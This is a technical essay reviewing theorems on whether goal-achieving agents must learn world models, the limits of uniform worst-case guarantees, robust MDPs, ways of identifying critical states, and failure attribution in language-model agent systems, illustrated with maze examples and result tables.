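An auditor loses this protection if they can establish the guarantee only for a narrower class of goals. For example, the class might include only goals for which a jam is never an advantage and the agent opens the door at most five times. An agent that ignores jams but otherwise plans perfectly achieves at least 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, of the best possible success rate on each of these goals. It therefore satisfies a uniform guarantee with δ = 0.05 over this class without having learned that the lock can jam.

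How much a guarantee implies about a hazard therefore depends on how often the goals expose the agent to it. If the agent faces a hazard of probability P on j occasions, ignoring it lowers the success rate by at most a fraction 1 − (1 − P)^j. As long as this fraction is below δ, the agent can meet the guarantee without knowing about the hazard. The calculation counts a jam only as a failed attempt, however serious its consequences.

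The theorem doesn't cover irreversible hazards. If a jam locked the door permanently, some states would become unreachable, and the agent couldn't repeat the transition 50 times to show what it knows. An accident that destroys the agent raises the same problem.

### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

Theorem 1 gives no useful bound for goals of depth one. Richens and colleagues asked whether this was a weakness of their proof or whether agents with such short goals don't need a world model. They answer this in Theorem 2 for *myopic* agents, which care only about the state they reach immediately after their first action. Even if a myopic agent chooses perfectly for every set of target states, its choices do not constrain any individual transition probability.

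A myopic agent only has to rank its actions. Suppose it is in front of the hatch and its goal is to be in the far room at the next step. It should push, because pushing is more likely to get it there than turning around. This is true whether the push works 76% of the time or 10%, so an auditor can't tell from the agent's choice which figure is right.

Richens and colleagues prove the result for every set of targets by considering an environment in which all actions have the same effect. Any pattern of choices is then optimal, whatever the probability, from 0 to 1, that the actions lead to a particular next state. An auditor who sees only the choices can't rule out this environment, so they can't narrow down the probability.

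Probe goals avoid the problem by separating the bet from the event. The agent bets with its first turn, which has no effect on whether the hatch later opens. By contrast, in a myopic goal, the action that expresses the agent's choice also produces the outcome. The shortest probe goal has a single trial and a depth of three, and reveals only whether P is above or below one half.

Theorem 2 shows that good performance on immediate goals isn't enough to infer that an agent knows how reliable the hatch is. A robot could always make the best next move without knowing how likely that move is to fail. The theorem doesn't imply that myopic agents lack world models, since an agent might have learned the hatch's exact reliability but have no occasion to show it.

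### Randomised agents and simpler goals

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is deterministic and can observe the complete state. Cifuentes removes both assumptions, in two steps.

A randomised agent might turn left 60% of the time and right the rest, so a single choice is weak evidence of what it knows. Cifuentes therefore looks at the probabilities with which the agent chooses. An agent that meets the guarantee must favour a bet that is clearly more likely to succeed than the other. With δ = 0.05, it must choose the better bet more than half of the time whenever that bet's chance of success exceeds 52.6%. As before, the cut-off at which the agent's preference changes gives an estimate of P. An auditor who sees only the agent's actions would have to ask each question many times to find this cut-off.

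The result requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tosses a coin for every bet would achieve at least half of the best possible success rate on the probe goals without knowing anything about P. Below this limit, the error still shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer, but the bound is looser:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = log( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) )

With 50 trials and δ = 0.05, the bound for a randomised agent is about 0.116 at P = 0.5, compared with 0.073 for a deterministic agent. For the 1-in-100 jam, the randomised agent's bound is about 0.047, nearly five times the true probability. Randomised agents must still learn something about their environment, but the theorem establishes even less about their knowledge of rare events than it does for deterministic agents.

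Cifuentes also shows that deterministic agents reveal a world model on much simpler goals. Each goal offers only two sequences, such as "turn left now, then get through the hatch on five pushes in a row" or "turn right now, then fail to get through on one push". With P = 0.76, five successes have a probability of 0.254 and a single failure has a probability of 0.24, so a perfect agent turns left. If the first sequence requires six successes, its probability falls to 0.193 and the agent turns right. These two choices alone show that P lies between 0.755 and 0.778.

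With m trials, the error is of order (log m)/m, which improves on the general 1/√n rate in Theorem 1. For a perfect agent, the original method has a slightly better theoretical error, of order 1/n, but its goals are far more complicated. Cifuentes's proof for the simpler goals also requires a failure rate below one half, and imperfect agents need goals about three times as deep.

They do worse for rare events. Cifuentes first asks whether the agent prefers a single occurrence of the event to m trials without it, and sets the estimate to zero if the agent prefers the trials. With 50 trials, a perfect agent prefers them whenever P is below about 0.056. The auditor would then conclude that the lock never jams and the agent never drops the key, although it drops the key one time in 20. The original method would also miss the jam, but would estimate the chance of dropping the key at about 0.04.

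### When the agent cannot see the full state

In a *partially observable* environment, the agent's observations may not reveal the true state. For example, its camera might not be able to tell the locked door from the closed hatch. Randomness can help in such environments. Cifuentes describes two states that look identical but require different actions to make progress. A deterministic rule based only on the current observation gets stuck in one of them, while an agent that picks its actions at random eventually gets through both.

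Cifuentes proves that the bound for randomised agents still holds in these environments. Surprisingly, it holds even if every state looks the same and the agent never knows where it is. This is because the probe goals have no time limit. After placing its bet, an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the hatch and push it as often as the goal requires, whether or not it notices. Its chance of success is the same as that of an agent that sees everything, so the only difficult decision is the first one, which requires knowing P.

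An agent could know the probability that the lock will jam, and place every bet about it correctly, but still not recognise when it is standing in front of the door that this is where the jam might happen. Cifuentes acknowledges that it is odd for an agent to be able to achieve a goal without realising it, and adds that the result might not hold if slow progress carried a penalty.

The result also depends on describing goals in terms of true states. If goals referred only to observations, an agent in an environment where every state looks the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an auditor could recover in such cases.

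Goyal and Yadav take a different approach to partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. They assume that the environment resets between episodes, which lets an auditor recreate a history of observations and question the agent again from the same point. Under this assumption, they show that an agent that is optimal on a sufficiently rich class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. If the auditor accepts a situation close to the original one instead of an exact match, the error grows only slightly and the number of samples needed falls exponentially.

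## Why one worst-case figure says little about the states that matter

We can infer a good deal about an agent from the fact that it meets a uniform guarantee. Lu and colleagues argue that the guarantee is nevertheless a poor tool for judging real agents. Their first argument is that a single failure rate for a large class of goals doesn't distinguish a dangerous fault from a harmless one. Their second is that no imperfect agent can keep this rate below a fixed level once the goals become long enough. The first argument is strong for agents that fail the guarantee, but the proof behind the second covers far fewer agents than its conclusion suggests.

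### A maximum hides where the failures are

Suppose someone seals the hatch in the maze, so the door is the only exit from the start room. A cupboard stands in the corner, but the agent never needs to open it to reach the far room. Agent C can do everything except open the cupboard, and agent D can do everything except open the door.

A tester gives both agents the same 20 goals: walking to each of the maze's 18 squares (ten in the start room and eight in the far room), opening the door, and opening the cupboard.

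| | Agent C (can't open the cupboard) | Agent D (can't open the door) |
|---|---|---|
| Goals achieved (of 20) | 19 | 11 |
| Worst failure rate over all 20 goals | 1 | 1 |
| Worst failure rate over the nine goals that require the door | 0 | 1 |

A single goal that the agent never achieves sets the worst failure rate to 1, and further failures can't raise it. An agent with both faults would also have δ = 1, and δ would still be 1 if its developer taught it to open the door. The developer therefore couldn't use δ to check whether training had fixed the fault that matters.

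Lu and colleagues likewise note that a single transition the agent handles badly can dominate the guarantee, even if the agent's successful routes hardly ever use it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains a related distinction in ordinary planning. A policy that is optimal from one starting point need not act sensibly in states it never visits from there, whereas a "uniformly optimal" policy has to do well from every starting point.

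Information is lost only when δ is high. If the tester found that an agent's worst failure rate over all 20 goals was 0.05, the agent would have to be good at opening both the door and the cupboard. How much the problem matters therefore depends on how many agents have a high δ. Lu and colleagues claim that every imperfect agent has a high δ if the goals are long enough.

### How repetition magnifies a small flaw

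Their claim is Proposition 3.1 of *World Models in Pieces*, which has three premises:

- The environment meets the same standard conditions that Richens and colleagues assume.
- The policy is deterministic and Markov, so it has no memory of the earlier history.
- The policy is not optimal. There is at least one goal ψ on which its failure rate is higher than some number γ > 0.

The proposition states that, for any δ between 0 and 1, there is then some goal on which the agent's failure rate exceeds δ.

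If δ is no larger than γ, then ψ itself is such a goal. For a larger δ, Lu and colleagues construct a longer goal in which the agent must achieve ψ, return to its starting state, achieve ψ again, and so on, N times in total. In each repetition, the agent's chance of success is less than 1 − γ times that of the best policy. The agent can't make up the difference on the way back, because the best policy returns to the start at least as reliably. The shortfalls therefore multiply:

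(the agent's probability of success) / (the highest probability of success) < (1 − γ)^N

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as N grows, and is at most 1 − δ once N is at least log(1 − δ) / log(1 − γ). For example, if γ = 0.01, the agent's success rate falls below half of the optimum after 69 repetitions, since 0.99⁶⁹ is just under 0.5, and below a tenth of the optimum after 230.

Lu and colleagues conclude that seeking uniform guarantees over all goals is futile, and that researchers should instead study what an agent can do on particular sets of goals.

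### What the proof assumes

The objections below don't come from a published critique. They follow from comparing the proposition with the steps of its proof.

The proposition's result comes mostly from its restriction to policies without memory. One example is the goal "eventually face the locked door and turn left, then eventually face the locked door and turn right". A deterministic policy without memory makes the same choice each time it is in that state, so it never achieves this goal. A policy that remembers its first turn can achieve it every time. All deterministic policies without memory therefore have δ = 1 over the full class of goals at a depth of two, so the 69 repetitions are unnecessary.

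This failure comes from a lack of memory. An agent could know every transition probability in the maze exactly and still be unable to turn left the first time and right the second. Richens and colleagues study a guarantee for agents that can use their history, so the agents in their theorem need not have this limitation. Even an agent that only tracks which sub-goals it has completed has enough memory to avoid the failure.

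The proof also assumes that the agent treats a repeated goal like a single one, since it raises the agent's success probability on ψ to the power N. But this kind of agent chooses its actions according to its goal, and "achieve ψ 69 times" is a different goal from "achieve ψ". The definition of a policy allows an agent in the original maze to head for the unreliable hatch when it has to succeed once, but fetch the key every time when it has to succeed 69 times in a row.

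The assumption is reasonable for an agent with a fixed false belief. If the agent believes picking up the key works only 70% of the time, it will probably prefer the hatch in every repetition. But the proposition doesn't state this premise about how the agent generalises.

Finally, the proof has no limit on depth. Lu and colleagues choose δ first and then make the goal as long as necessary, while Richens and colleagues fix the maximum depth n in advance. Suppose ψ consists of two sub-goals and each return to the start adds one more. A goal of depth 101 can then repeat ψ 34 times. An agent with a 1% chance of failing each repetition would fail the whole goal about 29% of the time, since 0.99³⁴ is about 0.71. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a guarantee with δ = 0.30 at depth 101.

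The long goals can also be hard for any policy to achieve. If the best policy achieves ψ with probability 0.95, it achieves 69 repetitions in a row only 2.9% of the time, and the agent "fails" by doing so about 1.5% of the time.

Part of the argument still holds despite these objections. An agent that repeats the same small misjudgement throughout a long task falls further and further behind the best policy, whether or not it has a memory. A guarantee for short goals therefore doesn't automatically extend to long ones, and any useful guarantee needs a stated goal depth.

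This also weakens one use of Theorem 1. According to Richens and colleagues, deep enough goals yield an accurate world model for any fixed δ below 1, but δ may grow with depth. If it grew as in the example with 34 repetitions, the error bound for an even-chance transition would fall from 0.084 at depth 101 to 0.068 at depth 299, then rise to 0.12 at depth 1,001.

The proposition does not show that agents with memory must violate a uniform guarantee at a fixed depth. Finding out whether they do requires testing them.

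### Agents with δ = 1 and fairly accurate models

Richens and colleagues ran such a test in a small simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. They generated the transition probabilities at random but limited each action in each state to five possible outcomes, so that the agent would have to plan to reach a particular state.

Each agent built a world model from a record of random actions in this environment, then planned as well as it could according to that model. The records ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps, and Richens and colleagues trained ten agents at each of 11 lengths.

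Richens and colleagues next tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices, without looking at the models inside them. They used a simplified version of their method with probe goals like those Cifuentes studies, which offer a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. The maximum depth ranged from 10 to 600.

At every level of experience and every depth, the agents had a failure rate of 1 on some goals. No uniform guarantee with a δ below 1 held, so Theorem 1 gave no useful bound on the error in the recovered models. Even so, the models were often fairly accurate. The table gives the average error over all transitions for some of the agents.

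| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Richens and colleagues also measured the greatest goal depth n at which an agent could keep its average failure rate to 0.04. The error fell roughly as 1/√n, so agents that could handle goals four times as deep had about half the error. Theorem 1 predicts similar scaling for agents with a uniform guarantee, but these agents had a bound only on their average failure rate.

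This n describes what the agent can do, whereas the depths in the table describe the goals the researchers asked it about. Asking the same agent about longer goals soon stops reducing the error. With 10,000 steps of experience, the error halves between depths 10 and 50 but hardly changes after that. The remaining error probably comes from the agent's model, because more experience does reduce it. At depth 600, twenty times as much experience cuts the error by a factor of five. The error in estimates based on random samples usually falls with the square root of the sample size, which would give a factor of about 4.5.

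An agent with a fairly good model can fail some goals completely. One likely reason is that long goals magnify small errors. Suppose a transition has a true probability of 0.5, the agent estimates it at 0.52, and the agent must choose between 100 successes in a row and 90 failures in a row. It picks the successes, because 0.52¹⁰⁰ is slightly larger than 0.48⁹⁰. But the failures are actually 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely, so an error of 0.02 in the model produces a failure rate of 99.9%.

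The least and most experienced agents had the same worst failure rate, although their average errors differed by a factor of five. These results strongly support the argument that the worst-case figure is uninformative.

These average errors are much weaker evidence that the agents understood any particular state. The environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions, so an error of 0.9 in one of them adds only 0.00045 to the average. Like an average score, a world model's average error can hide a serious failure, so an agent with an average error of 0.031 could still be badly wrong about the one transition on which its safety depends.

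### Worlds that are larger than the agent

Lu and colleagues have another reason, independent of Proposition 3.1, to doubt that real agents can meet uniform guarantees. They appeal to the *big world hypothesis* of Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, two reinforcement learning researchers. In their university lecture *Beyond the Markov Property*, Abel and Herrmann (2025) quote its main claim that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, adds in its summary of a talk by Javed that such an agent cannot represent the optimal policy.

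Faster computers may not solve this problem. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports Javed and Sutton's view that more computing power also lets agents sense the world in finer detail, so the world they have to deal with grows too. An agent that can't fit everything into its memory has to choose what to remember. Its knowledge will then be better in some places than in others, and a large enough class of goals is likely to include one that exposes a gap.

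This argument also applies to agents with memory, which makes it a better objection to uniform guarantees than the proposition is. But it is a claim about many problems rather than a theorem about all of them, and counting states can exaggerate how much an agent needs to know. Adding ten light switches to the maze would raise the number of states from 2,736 to about 2.8 million, because every combination of switch settings would count as a different state. An agent that stored a separate estimate for each state would then need over a thousand times as much memory, while one that had learned that the switches don't affect the door would need hardly any more.

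Researchers disagree about how far the real world can be compressed in this way. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which holds that the representations learned by different AI models are converging on a shared picture of reality. If so, an agent trained in a varied enough set of simulated worlds might transfer to the real one without further training.

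A small agent can also have a performance guarantee. Abel and Herrmann describe a 2022 result by Dong, Zhou and Van Roy about a learning agent with limited capacity in a complex environment. The result bounds how much worse the agent can perform than the best agent without capacity limits, and the gap depends on the agent's size and the environment's complexity. However, the gap may be large if the agent is far too small for its environment, and a bound on overall performance doesn't guarantee success on every goal.

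### The cost of planning for the worst case

Lu and colleagues compare the weakness of uniform guarantees with a well-known problem in robust planning. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, note that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which engineers often know only roughly. They and Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, replace each exact probability distribution with a set of possible ones and look for the policy with the best worst-case result over this set.

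A robust Markov decision process takes the worst case over possible environments, while a uniform guarantee takes it over goals. In both, a single extreme case determines the result, which can hide important differences between policies. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two states, only one of which gives a reward. From the other, one action leads to the rewarding state with probability ξ and another with probability 2ξ. The planner knows only that ξ is between 0 and 0.5.

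If ξ = 0, neither action ever works, so every policy has a worst-case return of zero. A planner who considers only the worst case has no reason to prefer either action, but the action that works with probability 2ξ is better for every other value of ξ. In the paper's example, if ξ is 0.5, always choosing the better action gives an expected return of about 6.2, compared with 4.5 for always choosing the other.

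Abate and colleagues suggest breaking ties among the policies with the best worst case by choosing one that no other policy can improve on in some environments without doing worse in others. They prove that such a policy always exists when the uncertainty about each state is independent of the uncertainty about the others, and show how to find it with little extra computation. Similarly, when agents C and D have equal worst failure rates, a tester could compare their failure rates on each goal.

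Robust planning can also be too pessimistic because of how researchers simplify the mathematics. Finding the best policy for an arbitrary set of possible environments is computationally hard. As *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) explains, researchers often make it manageable by letting the probabilities for each state and action vary independently. The planner must then prepare for an environment in which all of these probabilities take their worst values at once.

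Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a success probability between 0.90 and 0.99. If all ten probabilities can be 0.90 at once, the plan's guaranteed success rate is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If at most two can be that low and the rest are 0.99, the guaranteed rate is 75%. Abate and colleagues give the example of a drone flying in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't respond to the drone's plan, so treating it as an opponent may make the plan needlessly cautious.

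### When a worst-case bound is useful

The main advantage of a worst-case bound is that nobody has to know in advance which states matter. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem use past observations to construct a set of possible environments that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They look for the policy with the best worst-case performance over that set. An engineer can use this policy without knowing which estimates of the environment are wrong.

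A uniform guarantee over goals offers similar protection. If an agent has a failure rate of at most 0.05 on every goal in a broad class, and some goal in that class requires opening the door, then the agent can open it reliably even if the tester never realised the door was important.

A uniform guarantee over a small, well-chosen class of goals can also be attainable and informative. For the nine goals that require the door, agent C's worst failure rate is 0 and agent D's is 1. An agent can meet this guarantee without mastering the whole maze, and the tester can check every goal separately. Lu and colleagues' method for certifying single transitions also relies on a uniform bound over a small set of goals, so they object to very large classes of goals, not to worst-case bounds in general.

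But a small class of goals protects less than a large one, because someone has to decide what to include. For example, the agent that always turned away from the locked door still had δ = 0 over the goals within the start room.

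## What makes a state critical

A developer who wants to test an agent on a small, well-chosen class of goals has to know which states matter. People may call a state critical because many routes pass through it, because the agent loses a lot by choosing badly there, because a mistake there is permanent, or because the state comes up so rarely that tests miss it. These properties often occur together, but in some environments they belong to different states.

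### A map with a door and a ledge

Suppose an open door joins a near room and a far room, each with three places where the agent can stand. Within a room, the agent can step from any place to any other, and every place is one step from the door. One place in the far room holds a charger. Another, the corner, leads to a ledge. From the ledge, the agent can step back to the corner or step off and fall, which ends the run.

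The agent earns 20 points for reaching the charger and loses 1 point for every step. The best route from the near room takes two steps, through the door and then to the charger, and avoids the ledge. A wrong move at the door adds one step if the agent enters the far room at the wrong place, or two if it turns back, but a wrong move on the ledge makes the run fail.

### Position

Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, wanted to find states that would make useful subgoals for a learning agent. They measure how pivotal a state v is with *betweenness*, a quantity from network analysis:

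betweenness of v = Σ ( σ_st(v) / σ_st ) × w_st, summed over all pairs of other states s and t

Here σ_st is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σ_st(v) is the number of those that pass through v, and w_st is a weight for the pair. If all weights are 1 and each pair has a single shortest path, the betweenness of v is the number of pairs whose shortest path passes through v.

This is the case in our map, which has nine states including the floor below the ledge. The door lies on 18 shortest paths between the two rooms (nine in each direction), six between the near room and the ledge, and three from the near room to the floor, so its betweenness is 27. The corner has 18, the ledge has 7, and all other states have 0.

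In a grid version of the two rooms, Şimşek and Barto found that the two squares on either side of the doorway scored slightly higher than the doorway itself. We avoid this by making every place in a room adjacent to the doorway.

The weights can also reverse the ranking. If we count only journeys that end on the floor, the ledge scores 7, the corner 6 and the door 3. We can therefore use betweenness to find a hazard, but only if we already know which outcome to look for.

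An older method, from *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density* (McGovern and Barto, 2001), uses past runs instead of a map. It looks for states that are common in successful runs but not in unsuccessful ones. As Şimşek and Barto point out, the agent must succeed at least once before this method can start, and usually many more times before it works well. It also misses bottlenecks that aren't on the way to the current goal. In our map, every run from the near room that succeeds or ends in a fall passes through the door, so the door stands out less.

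### The stakes of a choice

Betweenness with equal weights ignores how much the agent stands to lose. Measures of the stakes use the *action value* Q(s, a), which is the total score the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* compares the best action with the average one:

value gap at s = (highest Q(s, a) over all actions) − (average Q(s, a) over all actions)

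A state counts as critical if the value of the best action exceeds the average value of all actions by more than a chosen threshold. A common variant uses the value of the worst action instead of the average.

On the ledge, stepping back is worth 18 points, because the agent then reaches the charger in two steps. Stepping off is worth −1. The average is 8.5, so the value gap is 9.5. At the door, the agent has six possible moves: one worth 19 points, two worth 18 and three worth 17. The average is 17.7 and the gap is only 1.3.

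| State | Betweenness | Best minus average action | Best minus worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 27 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Corner next to the ledge | 18 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Ledge | 7 | 9.5 | 19 |
| Remaining place in the far room | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Each place in the near room | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |

Ranking states by position (betweenness) puts the door first, while ranking them by stakes (the value gap) puts the ledge first. Both rankings are valid because they measure the effects of different failures. The value gap is a better guide to single mistakes because it assumes that the agent makes one wrong move and then acts well. But an agent that turns back at the door every time never reaches the charger, so the whole run fails. Betweenness is a better guide to such persistent failures because every route between the rooms passes through the door.

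Researchers first used measures of the stakes to decide where limited attention should go. Torrey and Taylor, in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied a teacher that can give a learning agent only a fixed number of suggestions, and found that the effect of the same amount of advice can depend on when the teacher gives it. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, selected important states to summarise an agent's behaviour for people. Participants who saw these summaries judged the agents' abilities more accurately than those who saw baseline summaries.

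A driving experiment in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* shows that such a list can reveal differences between policies that are not apparent from their average performance. The researchers trained two policies in a simulator until they had similar crash rates, about one in 700 time steps for the first and one in 640 for the second. The worse policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one had learned to handle. Sixty participants saw either ten critical states for each policy, a one-minute drive, or randomly chosen states. They then said how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only the group that saw the critical states was significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy.

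### Permanent mistakes and rare states

A transition is *irreversible* if no policy can reliably bring the agent back to the state it left. The stakes can be high without an irreversible transition. *I Don't Think So* (2021), a paper on comparing agents, gives the example of a car reaching its motorway exit. Driving past means a long detour, but the car can still get back. An irreversible transition can also be harmless, as in the version of DoorKey where the agent can't close the door after opening it.

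A fall from the ledge loses points and cannot be undone, so Theorem 1 does not apply to our map. A value gap reflects permanent damage only if the score does. In our map, an agent that falls loses only the points for the missed charger and a wasted step. If the designer also subtracted 10,000 points for a wrecked robot, the gap on the ledge would rise from 9.5 to about 5,010. Similarly, if a company scores an agent only on whether it completes a customer's request, the agent has no incentive to avoid deleting someone else's data along the way.

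Whether a step is irreversible can also depend on facts the agent doesn't know. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, meant to delete a database directory on a standby server, where the deletion would have done no lasting harm, but ran the command on the live server. The engineer stopped it within seconds, but most of the data was already gone. According to GitLab's public postmortem, the regular backups had been failing without anyone noticing. The company had to restore the database from a copy about six hours old, and permanently lost projects, comments and accounts created since then.

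Rarity is a different kind of property, because it depends on the mix of tasks and the agent's behavior as well as the environment. A cupboard that the agent almost never opens is rare but not critical, while the ledge can be both. Suppose the agent passes through the door once in every run but reaches the ledge in only one run in 1,000. If it chose randomly on each of these visits, it would lose an average of 1.3 points per run at the door and about 0.01 at the ledge. With the 10,000-point penalty, it would lose about 5 points per run at the ledge, even though the ledge would be just as rare.

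### Dangers the agent does not recognise

The table above uses the true action values, which developers rarely have. They usually substitute the agent's own estimates, which makes the method circular.

Suppose the agent believes that a staircase leads down from the ledge and that the charger is one step from the bottom. It then expects 18 points from stepping off, the same as from stepping back. The gap between its values on the ledge is therefore zero, so the most dangerous state on the map drops from the top of the list to the bottom. Its other values stay the same, so the developer can't tell from the rest of the list that something is wrong.

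The ledge appears on the list only if the agent already predicts that stepping off will turn out badly. But an agent that predicts this will usually step back. The list is therefore more complete for dangers the agent predicts well than for those it is likely to get wrong.

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* also describes a version that doesn't need action values. In this version, a state is critical if the agent's choice of action there has low entropy (roughly, little randomness), which means the policy strongly prefers a few actions. This works only if training has encouraged the agent to act randomly where its choice matters little, since otherwise nearly every state can look critical. This version can also miss critical states. An agent that considers both moves on the ledge equally good may choose between them at random, so the state would look unimportant.

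The researchers knew that a policy can overlook critical states. They give the example of a self-driving car that doesn't treat stopping at a red light as critical. They propose showing a person the list of states the policy treats as critical, so that the person can notice that red lights are missing. They tested this with 72 participants and the video game Pong, using lists with specific errors inserted. Participants trusted a policy significantly less when they saw it take a wrong action. When a critical state was missing from the list, their trust ratings did not fall, although there was weak evidence that they took control somewhat more often.

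### Outside sources and what they cost

One option is to calculate the action values with a model of the environment that is independent of the agent. In our map, a simulator that correctly represents the fall would put the ledge back at the top of the list. But someone has to build this simulator, and any hazard its designers overlook will be missing from it too.

Running such a simulator can also take a lot of computation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated action values for language-model agents by restarting runs from each step five times and averaging the final scores. They counted a step as critical if the estimated value changed sharply there. They calculate that such a procedure needs at least 650,000 calls to the model for 2,000 runs of 25 steps each. That figure matches a single restart from every step (25 + 24 + … + 1 = 325 calls per run), so five restarts would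 take more than three million. Even with five restarts, the estimates were often inaccurate, with values of 0 for early steps and 1 for later ones. The method also requires an environment that can return to the same task, which ruled out some of their test environments.

People can instead label critical states using knowledge that the agent lacks, but this takes time, and the quality of the labels is limited by the labeller's understanding of the task. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts find the step that caused each of 184 failures in systems of language-model agents. The work took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

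Records of past failures are more objective, since a fall from the ledge proves that it is dangerous even if the agent rates it as safe. But they include only dangers that have already caused harm. If the agent reaches the ledge in one run in 1,000 and steps off half the time, it will fall once in 2,000 runs on average. Collecting such failures is easy in a simulator, but in the real world an irreversible hazard is recorded only after an accident.

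A developer can combine these sources, because they have different gaps. An engineer might know about a ledge that the simulator lacks, and an accident report might describe a hazard that is missing from the simulator and unknown to the engineer. The developer can then use the combined list to design tests that put the agent in such states.

### From states to steps in language-model agents

The state of a language-model agent includes its whole conversation so far and the files, web pages and databases it works with. Two runs of the same task rarely pass through exactly the same state. Nobody can list all these states or draw the map that betweenness requires.

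Researchers can instead group steps by what the agent is doing. Lu and colleagues write that web tasks often depend on logging in, choosing the right version of a product and submitting a checkout form. They say that failures concentrate around a few such bottlenecks, but they cite earlier studies for this and don't test it themselves.

Another approach is to start with a failed run and work backwards to the step that caused the failure, which researchers call *failure attribution*. Zhang and colleagues define the cause with a thought experiment. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Step t is a *decisive error* if:

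Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

If several steps meet this condition, the earliest one counts.

This resembles the value gap, since both compare what the agent did with a better action at the same point. But in the corrected run, the later steps also change "to ensure correctness". Suppose the agent turns back at the door, returns, wanders on to the ledge and falls. If it had gone straight to the charger from the door and made no further mistakes, it would have succeeded. Under a literal reading of the definition, the failure is therefore due to the wrong turn at the door, which added two steps, instead of the fall that ended the run. The human experts may have avoided such results, because they were told to name the agent primarily responsible for the failure and the step where it went wrong.

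Their labels form the dataset Who&When, which covers 127 systems in which several agents work together on web research and similar tasks. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a language model could find the same steps. Ma, Zhu and colleagues later tried a more elaborate method on the same data in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). Their method reconstructs how each step depends on earlier ones, then estimates how much the outcome would have improved if the agent had acted well at a given step.

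| Method | Correct step in short logs (5–10 steps) | Correct step in long logs (5–130 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, reading the log step by step | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Causal method of Ma and colleagues | 36.2% | 18.2% |

The GPT-4o figures are for tests in which the model was also given the correct answer to the original task. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better. The advantage of the causal method is also uncertain, because it may have been measured on only about 18 failures. Ma and colleagues set aside a tenth of the logs for testing, and their figures may come from that tenth alone.

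Naming the responsible agent is easier than naming the step. When GPT-4o read the whole log at once, it picked the right agent in more than half of cases, but its choice of step was no better on average than a random guess. In 43% of the long logs, it chose a step within five of the right one, which would at least help a human investigator narrow the search.

### Do failures concentrate in a few steps?

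These studies label one step per failure, which can make it look as if a few critical steps cause most failures even when the risk is spread evenly. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent has an independent 2% chance of making a fatal error at each one. It fails in 33% of runs, and 82% of these failures contain exactly one error, although no step is more dangerous than any other. To show that risk is concentrated, researchers have to find that the same kinds of step keep causing failures across many runs.

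The Who&When data contains a hint of this. In the logs from Magentic-One, a system with several specialised agents, the web-browsing agent made more decisive errors than any other. But this finding covers only one component, and a web-browsing agent may take hundreds of different kinds of step. Zhang and colleagues also report that several agents made mistakes in many of the failed runs, and that the experts had to decide which mistake was the most serious. The labels therefore name a single cause even where there may have been several.

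Repairing a step tests whether it was critical more directly than labelling it does. Ma and colleagues took 50 failed runs, had GPT-4o rewrite the step that their method identified as the cause of the failure, and continued each run from there. In one run, GPT-4o changed a vague search for Oscar-winning films into a search for the winners of 2023. The success rate was 37.8% with these repairs, compared with 15.4% without a repair and 18.3% after a random modification.

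Some failures therefore depend on a step that can be fixed on its own. But more than 60% of the repaired runs still failed, and the experiment can't show whether this was due to a wrong diagnosis, a poor repair or a second error later in the run. The targeted repairs were also probably better written than the random changes, as well as better placed, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the right step. A fairer control would have GPT-4o carefully improve a randomly chosen step.

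Chen and colleagues studied successful runs instead. They asked GPT-4o to select the critical steps in expert demonstrations, such as making a plan, noticing key information, taking a decisive action or correcting a mistake. They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate the expert only at these steps. The table shows its average scores on ten kinds of task that appeared in training and four that didn't.

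| Steps used for training | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 60.5 | 36.2 |
| 30% selected by GPT-4o | 65.9 | 38.4 |
| 30% selected at random | 59.9 | 38.0 |
| 30% from the steps GPT-4o did not select | 56.2 | 29.9 |

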